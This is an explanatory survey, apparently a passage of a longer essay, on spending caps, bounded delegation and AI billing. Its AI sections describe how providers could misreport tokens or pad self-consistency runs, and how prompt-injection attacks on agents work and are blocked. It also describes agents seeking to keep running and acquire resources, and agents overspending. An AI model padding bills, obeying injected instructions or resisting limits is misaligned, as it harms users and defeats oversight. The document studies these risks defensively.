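Galperti reaches the same conclusion in a more general model, among rules that set caps and floors. The best rule includes category caps when the bias is weak enough, but relies on the overall limit alone when the bias is strong. In some settings with a weak bias, category caps make the overall limit unnecessary. A long list of spending limits may therefore not be a sign of distrust.

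Galperti's main application is to people who want to save but give in to spending in the moment. Some people set themselves separate budgets for food, clothes or entertainment, which psychologists and economists call mental budgeting. Galperti predicts that only people with a mild bias toward the present set such budgets, and cites a 2011 study by Antonides and colleagues as consistent with this. The result requires the agent to know something the principal doesn't about the relative merits of the categories. If the agent's only extra knowledge is how valuable spending is overall compared with saving, a limit on the total is usually enough.

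### Totals that turn out wrong

The 1/(12N) formula assumes that high needs at some machines offset low needs at others, but needs may rise together, as when a hard winter damages every machine in the branch. If every pair of needs has a correlation of 0.5, the error under a fixed total stays above 0.042 however many repairs there are. That is worse than the 0.040 from letting a manager with a $200 bias spend freely. Under the fixed total, the manager still divides the money as head office would, but the total is too small in a hard winter and too large in a mild one.

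Head office may also misjudge the average need. If it expects the average repair to cost $500 and the true figure is $650, repairs get $150 too little on average, and this shortfall per repair doesn't shrink as the number of repairs grows. With many independent repairs, a fixed total beats free choice only if head office's mistake about the average is smaller than the manager's bias.

Listokin (2014) applies this comparison to law and government in *Bounded Institutions*. A bounded rule sets an aggregate number, such as a budget, a quota or a grading curve, and lets an official decide who gets what within it. An unbounded rule has the official judge each case separately. This differs from the distinction between strict rules and discretion. A police officer told to ticket every driver above 80 miles per hour follows a strict rule with no aggregate limit, while an officer told to ticket the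 ten most dangerous drivers has a bound and considerable discretion.

Listokin's main example is the National Science Foundation, which awards research grants with money from the US Congress. Suppose the foundation values science more than Congress does but ranks proposals as Congress would. If Congress paid for every proposal the foundation thought worthwhile, it would pay for too many. With a fixed budget, the foundation funds the best proposals first and stops when the money runs out. If there are many proposals and their quality is predictable, Congress gets nearly the result it wants even though it can't judge the proposals itself.

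The number of requests a budget covers matters a great deal. Biologists submit thousands of independent requests for fairly cheap equipment, so an unusually good proposal from one laboratory tends to offset a weak one from another. Particle physicists occasionally ask for a machine that costs billions. Listokin argues that a regular budget makes little sense for such machines, because Congress should either build an accelerator or not, and competition among proposals can't restrain the foundation. He also argues against a fixed budget for the Federal Emergency Management Agency, whose needs depend on whether a catastrophic hurricane strikes.

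A bound can help even if the official has no lasting bias. Scientists may be too optimistic about all proposals one year and too pessimistic the next, and a fixed budget cancels a mistake that affects every proposal equally. If one field is in fashion, though, a single budget for all of science has the same weakness as the single total for ten machines, because the foundation can move money to that field. Listokin proposes a separate budget for each field, which would prevent this but leave fewer proposals under each budget.

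If the official already wants what the principal wants, a bound can only do harm. Listokin still concludes that governments may use bounds too little. His argument assumes that the official and the principal agree on which cases are better and by how much, and he acknowledges that several of his assumptions are unrealistic. Such agreement is plausible for an agency that is simply enthusiastic about its work, but much less so for an official who gives contracts to friends.

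Bounds also raise a fairness problem that squared errors don't measure, because each person's result depends on who else is in the group. A strong student in an exceptional class may get a lower grade than the same work would earn elsewhere. Listokin asks whether judges should face a limit on the total length of the sentences they impose. Under such a limit, a defendant's time in prison would depend partly on the crimes of strangers who came before the same judge. By contrast, the US government must pay for everyone who meets the legal criteria for Medicare, its health insurance programme for older people, however many qualify.

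## Paying AI providers by the token or by the job

A user who pays an AI provider by the token usually can't check how many tokens the model produced. The provider runs the model on its own computers and counts the tokens itself, and many of them are part of reasoning that the user never sees. The provider can therefore earn more by charging for tokens the model never produced, or by having the model produce more than the answer needs.

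### Charging for tokens the model never produced

A model can write the same text with different tokens. For example, it could write "Damascus" as "Dam" and "ascus", or as "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus". Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* that a provider could report four tokens instead of two and charge twice as much for an identical answer. Changing the count takes almost no computation.

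Price competition can make over-reporting tokens more tempting. Suppose an honest provider charges $10 per million tokens. A rival running the same model could advertise $5 and report twice as many tokens as it used. It would collect as much for each answer and attract customers who compare advertised prices.

One defence is to make providers disclose how likely the model was to choose each token. Many providers let a model pick only from the likeliest next tokens, those whose combined probability reaches a set level such as 95 percent. If "ma" was not among the likeliest tokens after "Da", the model can't have generated it there, and the user can dispute the bill. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the longest token sequence that would pass this check is NP-hard, so a provider has no known way to do it quickly in every case. But a provider can overcharge without finding the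 longest sequence. The researchers give a method that splits a few tokens, runs the model once over the result to check whether every token is plausible, and reports the true sequence if any token fails.

The researchers tested this on 600 prompts from LMSYS Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, using open models from the Llama, Gemma and Ministral families. With Llama-3.2-1B, the provider could overcharge by up to 11.2 percent when p was 99 percent, 1.8 percent when it was 95, and 0.28 percent when it was 90. The extra revenue more than covered the cost of the plausibility checks. These figures are for a high "temperature", a setting that makes unlikely tokens more common and suits creative writing. Disclosure therefore greatly limits overcharging when the provider restricts the model to likely tokens, as long as the provider doesn't falsify the probabilities. A provider that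 discloses nothing could charge for one token per character.

Charging by the character removes a provider's gain from splitting tokens, because the user can count the characters. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that no other kind of pricing does this when a bill is the sum of the prices of its tokens. A provider that charges $10 per million tokens, with an average of four characters per token, could switch to $2.50 per million characters and earn about the same overall.

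A provider that charged by the character would lose money on some answers, especially in languages where each token covers few characters. If the provider earned a 20 percent margin on Llama-3.2-1B under token pricing, about 92 percent of the model's answers would still be profitable under character pricing. But charging by the character doesn't stop a provider from making its model wordier, and users can't count the characters in hidden reasoning.

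### More computation than the answer needs

A provider that counts tokens honestly can still charge for wasteful work. Models often give better answers when they reason at length or make several attempts, and the provider decides how much of this to do. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) studies a market in which providers choose the amount of computation that maximises their profit.

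In the opening example, each percentage point of accuracy is worth 2 cents to the user, and providers charge 25 percent more than their costs. Provider A can run its model in a quick mode or a thorough one.

| Provider A's mode | Accuracy | Cost | Price | User's gain | Provider's profit | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 70% | $0.25 | $0.31 | $1.09 | $0.06 | $1.15 |
| Thorough | 90% | $1.00 | $1.25 | $0.55 | $0.25 | $0.80 |

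Provider B is less efficient, and the user would gain only 38 cents from its best offer. The user therefore buys from A whichever mode A uses, and A chooses the thorough one because it earns four times as much profit that way. The extra accuracy is worth 40 cents and costs 75 cents to produce.

Competition limits this waste but does not eliminate it. If users always choose the best offer, the provider that can offer them the most keeps adding computation as long as its offer still beats the best any rival could make.

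The researchers estimated the loss by simulating a market with nine providers, each running a different Llama or Qwen model on school mathematics problems. A provider could generate up to 64 answers per problem, and a scoring program chose the best. The researchers took prices from published rates but assumed the 25 percent markup and the value of accuracy. The market lost 16 percent of the surplus it could have produced. In a second market, with three reasoning models, the loss was 0.6 percent, so the loss depends heavily on which providers compete.

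The paper proposes an auction in which each provider bids a price and a level of quality. The provider whose bid offers the most value minus price wins the job. The user then pays a price that leaves them the same gain as the second-best bid offered. In the example, A does best by bidding its quick mode at its cost of $0.25, and B bids its quick mode, which is worth $1.00, at its cost of $0.50. A wins, and the user pays $0.90 for an answer worth $1.40, which leaves them the $0.50 gain that B offered. A keeps all the surplus its bid adds beyond B's, so it chooses the mode with the largest surplus.

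The auction restores the full surplus of $1.15, but the user gains 5 cents less than before because B is a weak competitor. Users do better when the two best bids are close. In the simulated market with nine providers, the auction cut the number of answers per problem from 16 to 2 and raised users' gains by 29 percent, while providers' profits fell by 28 percent. With the three reasoning models, users gained 2.8 percent and provider profit tripled. The platform running the auction would need a reliable way to measure quality, and bidders might collude.

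### Repeated attempts that look necessary

A provider can also have a model answer the same question many times and return the most common answer, a technique called self-consistency. The user pays for every attempt. Qiu, Artola Velasco and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) show in *Strategic Self-Consistency* that publishing a rule for when to stop and disclosing all the answers in order isn't enough to reassure the user.

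Suppose the rule is to stop once any answer has appeared twice. The model answers 12 and then 12 again, so an honest provider stops. A dishonest provider asks again, gets 15, places it before the last answer and reports 12, 15, 12. The sequence now appears to meet the rule only at the third attempt, so the user pays for three attempts instead of two. The model produced every answer on the list, and the provider changed only their order. The provider can repeat this until it draws an answer that would trigger the rule.

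Qiu and colleagues tested the method with a more realistic rule that stops once the leading answer is about 95 percent likely to be the model's most common answer. The table shows the number of unnecessary answers per question on school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (AIME) and graduate-level science (GPQA).

| Questions | Llama-3.2-3B, mean | Llama-3.2-3B, median | Qwen2.5-7B, mean | Qwen2.5-7B, median | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, mean | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, median |
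|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 13.5 | 0 | 6.0 | 0 | 3.1 | 0 |
| AIME | 101.0 | 5 | 82.0 | 3 | 69.6 | 3 |
| GPQA | 22.8 | 0 | 18.2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The means are much higher than the medians because a few questions allow hundreds or thousands of extra answers. The model's answers to these questions are split between two options, so each new attempt is likely to delay the stopping point. The means also depend partly on the experiment's limit of 5,000 extra answers, which were drawn from 32 or 128 recorded answers per question.

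The provider in these tests also stopped before an auditor could catch it. The auditor used the most powerful statistical test for a single list of answers and could accuse an honest provider at most 10 percent of the time. Raising or lowering that limit made little difference. An auditor who combined evidence from many questions would have a better chance, because the provider would have to make every list look innocent.

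### Less computation than the price assumes

A provider paid a fixed price for each job no longer gains by adding tokens to the bill. But if it pays for its own computation, it earns more by computing less, as in the supplier search.

Under either kind of pricing, the provider can also save money by running a cheaper model than the one it advertises. With per-token pricing, it can charge the large model's rate while a small model writes the answer. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Cai and colleagues, who compared detection methods and concluded that the substitution is hard to detect from the answers alone.

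How much a fixed price discourages computation depends on who pays for the computation. In *Who Pays for Thinking?*, Feng and Stiller (2026) distinguish the firm that sells the model's answers from the cloud company that owns the computers. Under their metered rule, the user pays a base charge plus a price for every token of hidden reasoning and every discarded attempt. Under their fixed rule, the user pays the same amount however many attempts the model makes. The cloud company pays for the computation, and either company may decide how many attempts the model makes.

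| Who decides | What the firm pays the cloud | Metered billing favours more attempts | Fixed price favours more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | A rate per hour of computing | If the extra tokens bring in more than the extra hours cost the firm | No |
| Firm | A flat fee | Yes | No preference |
| Firm | A share of revenue | Yes | No preference |
| Cloud | A rate per hour of computing | If the rate exceeds the cloud's own cost | If the rate exceeds the cloud's own cost |
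| Cloud | A flat fee | No | No |
| Cloud | A share of revenue | If its share of the extra revenue exceeds its extra cost | No |

A fixed price doesn't always make the firm cut corners. The firm has no reason to avoid an extra attempt if it bears none of the cost, but it prefers fewer attempts if it bears even a small part. The service also exists only if both companies expect a profit.

### Two billing rules on 106 coding tasks

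Feng and Stiller measured the effect of extra attempts at 106 programming tasks from LiveCodeBench, a public test set. A model made either one or eight attempts at each task. The service delivered the first program that passed a set of screening tests, or nothing if none passed. A separate check then tested whether the delivered program was correct.

They combined the measurements with published token prices and estimated hardware costs. To make the two rules comparable, they set the fixed price at the average of the metered bills for one and eight attempts. The results below, per 1,000 tasks, are from one run of the Qwen3.8 model with its reasoning mode off and revenue split equally between the firm and the cloud.

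| Amount | Metered, one attempt | Metered, eight attempts | Fixed price, one attempt | Fixed price, eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's bill | $14.27 | $98.55 | $57.77 | $57.77 |
| Cost of computation | $18.67 | $37.15 | $18.67 | $37.15 |
| Firm's profit | $7.13 | $49.27 | $28.89 | $28.89 |
| Cloud's profit | −$11.54 | $12.13 | $10.22 | −$8.26 |

Running eight attempts instead of one multiplies the metered bill by seven but only doubles the cost, because the computer can work on several attempts at once. The companies supply eight attempts under metering, because the cloud loses money on one, but only one under the fixed price, because it loses money on eight. The number of attempts is the same whichever company decides.

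Whether eight attempts are worth having depends on the value of a correct answer. In this run, they produced 19 more correct programs and 8 more incorrect ones, at an extra cost of about 1.8 cents per task. Dividing the extra cost by the extra correct programs per task gives about 10 cents for each additional correct program. Each one also brings 8/19 of an additional wrong program and about three hours of additional waiting, added up over all the tasks. As long as users would buy the service under both rules, metering therefore produces more surplus when a correct answer is worth more than

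v* = $0.10 + 0.42d + 2.97h,

where d is the harm done by a wrong answer and h is the cost of an hour's waiting, both in dollars.

If wrong answers and waiting cost the user nothing, the threshold is 10 cents, but users would buy neither service at that value. They would buy the fixed-price service once a correct answer was worth about 12 cents, and the metered one only above about 15 cents. Between 12 and 15 cents the fixed price does better because the metered service has no buyers, and above 15 cents metering does better. If a wrong answer and an hour's waiting each cost the user $1, the threshold rises to $3.49, but users would buy the metered service once a correct answer was worth about $1.90. Between those two values, users would pay for eight attempts even though the fixed price would produce more surplus.

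With the reasoning mode on, metering again led to eight attempts and the fixed price to one, except for a tie in one of three runs. Revenue from the older Qwen3.5 model couldn't cover its costs under either rule. For Qwen3.8 without reasoning, replacing the revenue share with a flat fee of $28.89 per 1,000 tasks stopped the metered service, because the firm couldn't pay the fee out of the bill for one attempt and the fee was too low for the cloud to cover the cost of eight. The two companies missed a joint profit of $61.40.

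These calculations of what suppliers would choose use real measurements of the models but not of the suppliers. They also depend on the prices. The fixed price is four times the metered bill for a single attempt, so a competitor might undercut it. With the other assumptions unchanged, the switch between one and eight attempts holds only when the cloud's share of revenue is between about 39 and 60 percent.

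### Paying a share of the result

A user who can measure the value of the result could pay the provider a share of it. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* works out what that share should be. Suppose a model that uses x tokens produces a result worth

M(1 − e^(−kx)).

Here M is the value of the best result the model could reach, and k measures how quickly it gets there. Each token adds less value than the one before.

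Each token costs the provider c, and the provider receives a share α of the value. It keeps adding tokens until its share of what the next token adds, αMk × e^(−kx), equals c. The result is then worth

M(1 − τ/α), with τ = c/(Mk).

Since the first token adds Mk of value, τ is the cost of that token as a fraction of the value it adds. If the provider's share α is no higher than τ, even the first token earns the provider no more than it costs, so the provider does nothing. Otherwise, the user keeps (1 − α)M(1 − τ/α), which is largest when α = √τ. The table shows the outcome for M = $100 and τ = 0.04.

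| Provider's share | Value of the result | User keeps | Provider's profit | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 10% | $60 | $54 | $2.33 | $56.33 |
| 20% | $80 | $64 | $9.56 | $73.56 |
| 40% | $90 | $54 | $26.79 | $80.79 |
| 100% | $96 | $0 | $83.12 | $83.12 |

The user does best by paying the provider 20 percent of the result's value. The result then reaches 80 percent of the model's ceiling, and the user keeps 80 percent of that, or 64 percent of the ceiling. The provider uses half as many tokens as it would if it received the whole value. Raising its share to 40 percent would add $10 to the result's value but $20 to the payment, so the user accepts the lower quality.

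The share also determines which model the provider uses. Suppose the $100 ceiling is now for a strong model with τ = 0.10, and the provider also has a cheap model with a $60 ceiling and τ = 0.04. When the provider's share is small, the provider bears the extra cost of the strong model but most of the extra value goes to the user, so the provider uses the cheap model. It switches to the strong model when its share reaches about 40 percent.

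If only the strong model were available, the user would do best to pay about 32 percent. But at that share, this provider would use the cheap model. The user does better to pay 40 percent and keep $45 of the strong model's result than to pay 20 percent and keep $38.40 of the cheap model's. If the strong model had the lower τ, the provider would choose it at any share that made the work worthwhile, even if its tokens cost more.

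The researchers fitted these curves to small open models on mathematics and general-knowledge questions. On the mathematics questions, Llama-3.2-1B levelled off at 50 percent accuracy and Llama-3.2-3B at 82 percent. The formula predicted a switch to the larger model at a share of 37 percent. A learning program that played the provider, using only information about its own earnings, switched at 41 percent. Most other pairs of models gave similarly close results. But the researchers chose the token costs themselves, usually so that a switch would occur. The experiment therefore tests whether a provider could learn to behave as the formula predicts, not how commercial providers behave.

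Reasoning models complicate the contract because they use many tokens before they produce any correct answers. In the fitted curves for the mathematics questions, a small DeepSeek reasoning model used nearly 1,000 tokens before that point, compared with 134 for Llama-3.2-1B. The DeepSeek model could reach 75 percent accuracy, but at the assumed costs no share, even 100 percent, would have persuaded the provider to use it instead of the Llama model.

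### Checking only some of the answers

Paying by result is easy when the questions have known answers. For most jobs, somebody has to judge the work, and judging it carefully can cost more than the answer. Saig and colleagues give an example in which inspection costs the user exactly as much as they would have gained from the better model. Their contracts therefore start with a cheap test and use a thorough inspection only when the test result calls for one.

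Suppose a good model costs the provider $1 to run and produces an answer worth $5, while a cheap model costs nothing to run and produces a worthless answer. An inspection costs the user $4 and always reveals which model the provider used. The good model passes a free automatic test 90 percent of the time, and the cheap model passes it 70 percent of the time. The table compares four contracts that each pay just enough to get the provider to use the good model.

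| Contract | Average payment | Average cost of inspection | User's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect every answer | $1.00 | $4.00 | $0 |
| Use only the free test | $4.50 | $0 | $0.50 |
| Inspect half the answers at random | $2.00 | $2.00 | $1.00 |
| Inspect only answers that fail the free test | $3.33 | $0.40 | $1.27 |

Relying on the free test is expensive because the cheap model passes it so often. The user has to pay $5 per pass before the good model's extra passes cover its $1 cost. If failures are inspected, a provider that used the good model loses nothing from a failed test, so a payment of $3.33 is enough.

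In principle, larger rewards would let the user spend almost nothing on inspection. The user could inspect one answer in 100 and pay $100 if the inspection confirmed the good model, and nothing otherwise. The average payment would be $1, inspections would cost 4 cents per answer, and the user would gain $3.96. Inspecting one answer in a million and promising $1 million would be better still. Saig and colleagues show that if rewards can keep growing, there is no best contract, because the user can always gain by inspecting less often and promising more. Few providers would accept such a gamble or trust the user to pay.

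They therefore consider two restrictions, either of which ensures that a best contract exists. One forbids paying more for an inspected answer than for an uninspected one, as in the table. The other assumes that the user can't commit in advance to how often they will inspect. Finding the best contract is practical when the provider has only a few models to choose from, but in general even approximating it is NP-hard.

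### What providers could do and what they do

These studies use proofs, simulations and the researchers' own tests to show that cheating or wasteful computation could be profitable. They do not measure how often commercial providers do either. Qiu and colleagues claim only that padding a list of attempts is technically feasible and profitable.

The case for expecting AI providers to misreport tokens draws on misconduct in other industries. Artola Velasco and colleagues cite carmakers that falsified emissions data and market manipulation in finance, and they note that many smaller AI providers have little reputation to lose. The examples from other industries show that contracts and reputation sometimes fail to deter large firms, but not how often AI providers misreport tokens. Misreporting would breach the providers' terms of service and might leave evidence in their records.

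Heavy use of computation is a more plausible worry than false token counts, because it requires no deception. A provider may set its model to reason at length to raise revenue, or because it sincerely believes that customers want better answers. The bill would be the same either way, so to identify the motive, an outsider would need to know how much the extra reasoning improved the answers and what the provider knew about that.

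In principle, false token counts and substituted models are easier to detect. Secure hardware or cryptographic proofs could show that a provider ran the stated model and reported its output truthfully. Qiu and colleagues consider this feasible for open models, but difficult or impossible for proprietary ones, because their owners won't disclose how the models run.

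## Proposals for limiting what an AI agent may spend and do

Even if a provider bills honestly for every token, a user can get a huge bill because the model did far more work than the job needed. Several proposals therefore treat the model, rather than the provider, as the agent, and limit both the model and the tools it can use.

### Services that finish

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argued that AI could consist of many services that each deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". Much of the early research on advanced AI had instead imagined a single powerful agent pursuing open-ended goals.

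He wanted to avoid a danger the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in 2014. An agent with almost any long-term goal has reason to keep itself running, prevent changes to its goal, become more intelligent, develop better technology and acquire resources, because each makes the goal easier to reach. Even a narrow goal can have this effect. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking in about 1990 that a machine trying to play the best possible chess could set out to turn everything within reach into chess-playing machinery.

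A translation system, however intelligent, would have no use for extra computers next month, because its task ends with the text it has to translate. Developers can also train a service for both efficiency and quality, which discourages computation that doesn't help with the task. Given a fixed budget, such a service would not divert any of it from the task, because it would have nothing else to spend the money on.

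The argument applies only to tasks that really are limited. An agent asked to run an online shop for a year has a time limit, but throughout that year it has good reason to acquire resources and keep itself running. Drexler also accepts that people and companies could use limited services to pursue unlimited goals.

### The parts of an agent contract

While Drexler described what kind of system to build, *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) proposes a way to enforce limits on existing systems. It opens with a reported case from late 2025, in which two of the four agents in a research system kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a bill of $47,000. The paper cites an article on the website Tech Startups and does not name the team behind the system, so the figure is hard to verify.

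An agent contract has seven parts. For an agent that reviews changes to computer code, they might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Input | The code and the proposed change |
| Output | A summary, a list of problems and a verdict, with at least 80 percent of problems correctly identified |
| Skills | Reading and running code, but not making payments |
| Resources | 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside services and $5 |
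| Time | 30 minutes |
| Success criteria | The agent has reviewed every file and reached the required quality |
| Termination conditions | A resource or the time runs out, the user cancels, or a serious error occurs |

The list of skills caps the agent's authority, and the resource limits set a fixed budget for each resource. The agent has to stop when it exhausts any one of these budgets, so it can't continue after its 50th outside call even if it has tokens left. It fulfils the contract if it meets enough of the success criteria before then, and otherwise violates it. The contract can also expire, or the user can cancel it.

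The model's instructions state how much of the budget remains, but models don't always follow them, so a separate program checks spending after every action and stops the agent at the limit. This program can't measure spending during a call to the model, because the provider reports token use only when the call ends. An agent with 1,000 tokens left could start a call that uses 20,000, and the program could only prevent the next one. Capping the length of each answer reduces the overshoot.

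### Dividing a budget among sub-agents

An agent with a large job may hand parts of it to other agents. Under Ye and Tan's rule, the budgets it grants them cannot add up to more than its own budget B:

b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ B.

Suppose an agent has 100,000 tokens to produce a report. It keeps 10,000 in reserve and divides the rest among three workers according to how hard it expects their tasks to be. When a worker finishes, its unused tokens go into the reserve, and other workers can draw on them.

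| Worker | Tokens granted | Tokens used | Change to the reserve | Reserve afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 40,000 | 25,000 | +15,000 | 25,000 |
| Analyst | 30,000 | 38,000 | −8,000 | 17,000 |
| Writer | 20,000 | 20,000 | 0 | 17,000 |

If the researcher takes on assistants, they have to share its 40,000 tokens. Without this rule, an agent with a limit of 100,000 tokens could pass on the full limit to each of three workers, who could then use 300,000 tokens in total. If each worker passed on the same limit to three assistants, the assistants could use another 900,000.

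The rule limits how many tokens agents grant, but an agent can use more than it was granted. In one of Ye and Tan's trials, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the program stopped it. If the researcher above also used 56,000 and the other two workers spent their full shares, the total would reach 106,000. So the program also has to track the total and stop the last worker early.

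Ye and Tan also let workers request their own budgets, with a cap on each request. A worker could then request more than it needs, and the cap would limit the excess without revealing the true need.

### What the experiments compared

Ye and Tan ran four experiments with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, two of Google's cheaper models from 2025.

| Task | Conditions compared | Main result |
|---|---|---|
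| 70 programming problems | 50,000 tokens and at most 3 rounds of revision, against no token limit and at most 6 rounds | 90 percent fewer tokens, with 52.9 percent of problems solved instead of 60.0 percent |
| 50 research reports | 100,000 tokens shared by three agents, against no limits | Grants never exceeded the total |
| 50 logic puzzles | Three contracts with 30, 60 or 90 seconds and increasing amounts of reasoning | 70, 76 and 86 percent solved |
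| 24 crisis messages | A quality threshold and a limit on rounds, against neither | 23 percent fewer tokens and similar quality |

The 90 percent reduction comes from the programming problems, where average use fell from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. The 50,000-token limit probably had little to do with it. Runs under the contract had a standard deviation of about 3,200 tokens, so few can have come near the limit. The lower limit on rounds and the reminders about the budget are more likely causes, but the experiment changed everything at once, so it can't separate their effects.

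The contract may also have reduced the number of correct answers. The agents solved 37 problems with it and 42 without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If the difference is real, the contract saved about 436,000 tokens for each solution lost. At $10 per million tokens, that saving is worthwhile only if a solved problem is worth less than about $4.40. The contract also made token use far more predictable, since the standard deviation without it was about 73,000 tokens.

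In the research experiment, reports from agents under contract varied much less in quality than those from unlimited agents, although one extremely poor report in the unlimited group accounted for most of that difference. In the crisis experiment, one unlimited agent kept evaluating its own draft and never submitted anything.

The logic puzzles had no unlimited group. Time ran out on 26 percent of puzzles under the 30-second contract and 10 percent under the 90-second contract. If those timeouts count as failures, accuracy on the finished puzzles was about the same under both contracts, so the gain may have come from the longer deadline rather than the extra reasoning.

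A formal contract may also be more than many users need. Ye and Tan compared eight popular toolkits for building AI agents and found that all of them already offer limits on time and on the number of rounds. Either limit would have stopped the reported eleven-day loop if the team had set it.

### Limits on harm as well as money

A budget does little to prevent cheap but harmful actions, such as the command that could erase the supplier records, and attackers can exploit this. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read, such as one to email confidential files to a stranger. Muruaga (2026) argues in *Bounded Agents* that the damage from such an attack depends on what the agent is authorized to do, and that software outside the model should therefore check every action.

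Muruaga's system sets six ceilings at the start of a session:

- how many times one agent can pass authority to another
- how much damage the actions could do in total, which Muruaga calls the blast radius
- how many irreversible effects the agents may cause
- how sensitive the data they use may be
- how far they may combine actions across different domains
- how much they may spend on computing

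The agents can't raise these ceilings, and each ceiling can only stay the same or fall as authority passes down the chain.

The potential damage is a score between 0 and 1. By default, the weights are 0.4 for how many people or systems an action could affect, 0.4 for how hard the action would be to undo, and 0.2 for how sensitive the data is.

| What the agent touches | Reach | Irreversibility | Sensitivity | Score |
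|---|---|---|---|---|
| One user's calendar entry | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| Shared team document | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.40 |
| Customer's personal record | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| Email to an outsider | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.78 |
| Live company database | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.88 |

Suppose the first agent has a ceiling of 1.0 and changes a team document, which uses 0.40. By default, a sub-agent's ceiling is 70 percent of its parent's, or 0.70, and the 0.40 already used counts against it. The sub-agent has 0.30 left, enough to change two calendar entries but not another team document. It could not email an outsider even with its full 0.70 available, because that uses 0.78.

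Irreversible effects and sensitive data need their own limits because a combined score lets low scores for some kinds of harm offset a high score for another. An irreversible payment that affects one person and reveals little might score 0.1 for reach, 1.0 for irreversibility and 0.1 for sensitivity. Its combined score of 0.46 is barely more than the 0.42 for changing three calendar entries. A highly secret file that belongs to one user and is easy to restore could score 0.32, less than an ordinary team document. Measuring harm in money has the same defect to a greater degree, because a refund cannot undo the disclosure of a secret.

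Muruaga also forbids certain combinations of actions. An agent may have permission to read confidential documents and to email outsiders, but once it has done one, the system blocks the other. This prevents an agent from splitting a forbidden act into permitted steps. The system also compares each action with the purpose the user declared at the start, and it requires human approval for the most harmful actions.

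### How well the harm limits worked

Muruaga tested the system on AgentDojo, a public set of tasks for AI agents in office work, banking, travel and workplace messaging. He simulated a model under an attacker's complete control by inserting a harmful action after the model's first legitimate one.

| Kind of attack | Success without the system | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data or money out | 75 to 100 percent | 0 |
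| Destroying data | 38.6 percent | 4.0 percent |
| Other unwanted changes, such as false calendar entries | 90.5 percent | 12.1 percent |

These results provide little evidence about the six ceilings, because most of the blocking came from the forbidden combinations and the declared purpose. Muruaga tested the ceilings mainly in 99 scripted scenarios with chains of up to eight handovers. The software gave the intended answer each time, so it works as designed, but the tests don't show whether users would choose good limits.

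The list of forbidden combinations also has to be complete. On another public test, InjecAgent, the full list stopped all 544 attempts to steal data, but when one pair was missing, about 40 percent succeeded. Of the attacks that needed only one permitted action, 60 percent still worked. The system also failed to stop an agent that read a file in one session and emailed it in the next, because its record of past actions ends with the session.

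This protection reduced the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that the agent completed by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person approved the actions that required approval, and by 13.9 points when nobody did. Progent, a rival system with rules for each tool, also blocked every attack in a direct comparison and had a similar effect on ordinary tasks.

### Mandates for payments

Existing payment systems assume that a person clicks "buy". When an AI agent does so instead, the seller can't tell whether the user authorised the purchase or whether it matches what the user wanted, and it is unclear who bears the loss if something goes wrong. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a standard designed to show the seller that the user agreed to the purchase.

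Under AP2, the user gives permission through a mandate, a digitally signed record of what the agent may buy. In a sample from AP2's documentation, a user asks for "some cool red shoes in my size", requires that they be refundable, and sets an expiry time. The sample lets the agent buy without showing the user the basket. It names no merchant and has no field for a price, so the agent could buy a refundable $900 pair.

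Version 0.2 of the standard allows much stricter limits. According to a summary by the payments company Eco, a mandate can set a total budget, a range for the amount of each payment, the permitted sellers and payment methods, a range of dates, and a maximum number of repeat purchases.

The user first signs an open mandate containing these limits on a "trusted surface", AP2's term for a screen that other parties trust to obtain informed consent. When the agent finds something to buy, it signs a closed mandate for that one purchase with its own digital key. The verifying parties then check the purchase against every limit, as Eco explains. The open mandate names the agent's key, so a sub-agent without that key can't use the mandate. The standard also recommends the shortest expiry time that still lets the agent finish.

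A limit on each payment doesn't limit the total. A mandate for up to three payments of up to $150 each lets the agent spend $450. A total budget of $150 would prevent this and make order splitting pointless, but someone has to add up the purchases, since each seller sees only its own sale. The firm that supplies the payment credentials is well placed to do this because it receives the signed receipts.

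An agent can stay within limits on amount, merchant and date and still choose badly. If two permitted shops sell the same shoes for $90 and $120, either purchase satisfies a $150 mandate. The agent might pick the more expensive shop because it pays the agent's provider a commission.

### Authority and loyalty in agency law

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) draws on the common law of agency, the long-standing court-made rules for people who act on behalf of others. These rules limit an agent's authority and impose a duty of loyalty.

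Limits on authority can rule out actions that a budget would allow. Kolt imagines a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction sets a budget and a deadline but doesn't specify the website, the goods, the customers or the marketing methods. Buying fake reviews might fit both limits, but a reasonable agent would not assume that the user wanted fraud. The law requires an agent to infer reasonably what the principal wants, and sometimes to ask.

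The duty of loyalty forbids an agent to profit from the principal's transactions, help the other side, compete with the principal, or use the principal's property or confidential information for itself or a third party. In the shoe example, the provider receives the commission, not the model, so the duty would have to cover the provider's gains too. Kolt notes that evidence of AI agents pursuing their own interests is limited but growing, and that for-profit companies build the most advanced agents.

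Agency law also restricts delegation more than Ye and Tan do. An agent can normally appoint a sub-agent only if it reasonably believes the principal consents, or in an emergency when it can't reach the principal, and it remains responsible for what the sub-agent does. Under Ye and Tan's agent contracts, the parent agent can hire any number of workers within its budget.

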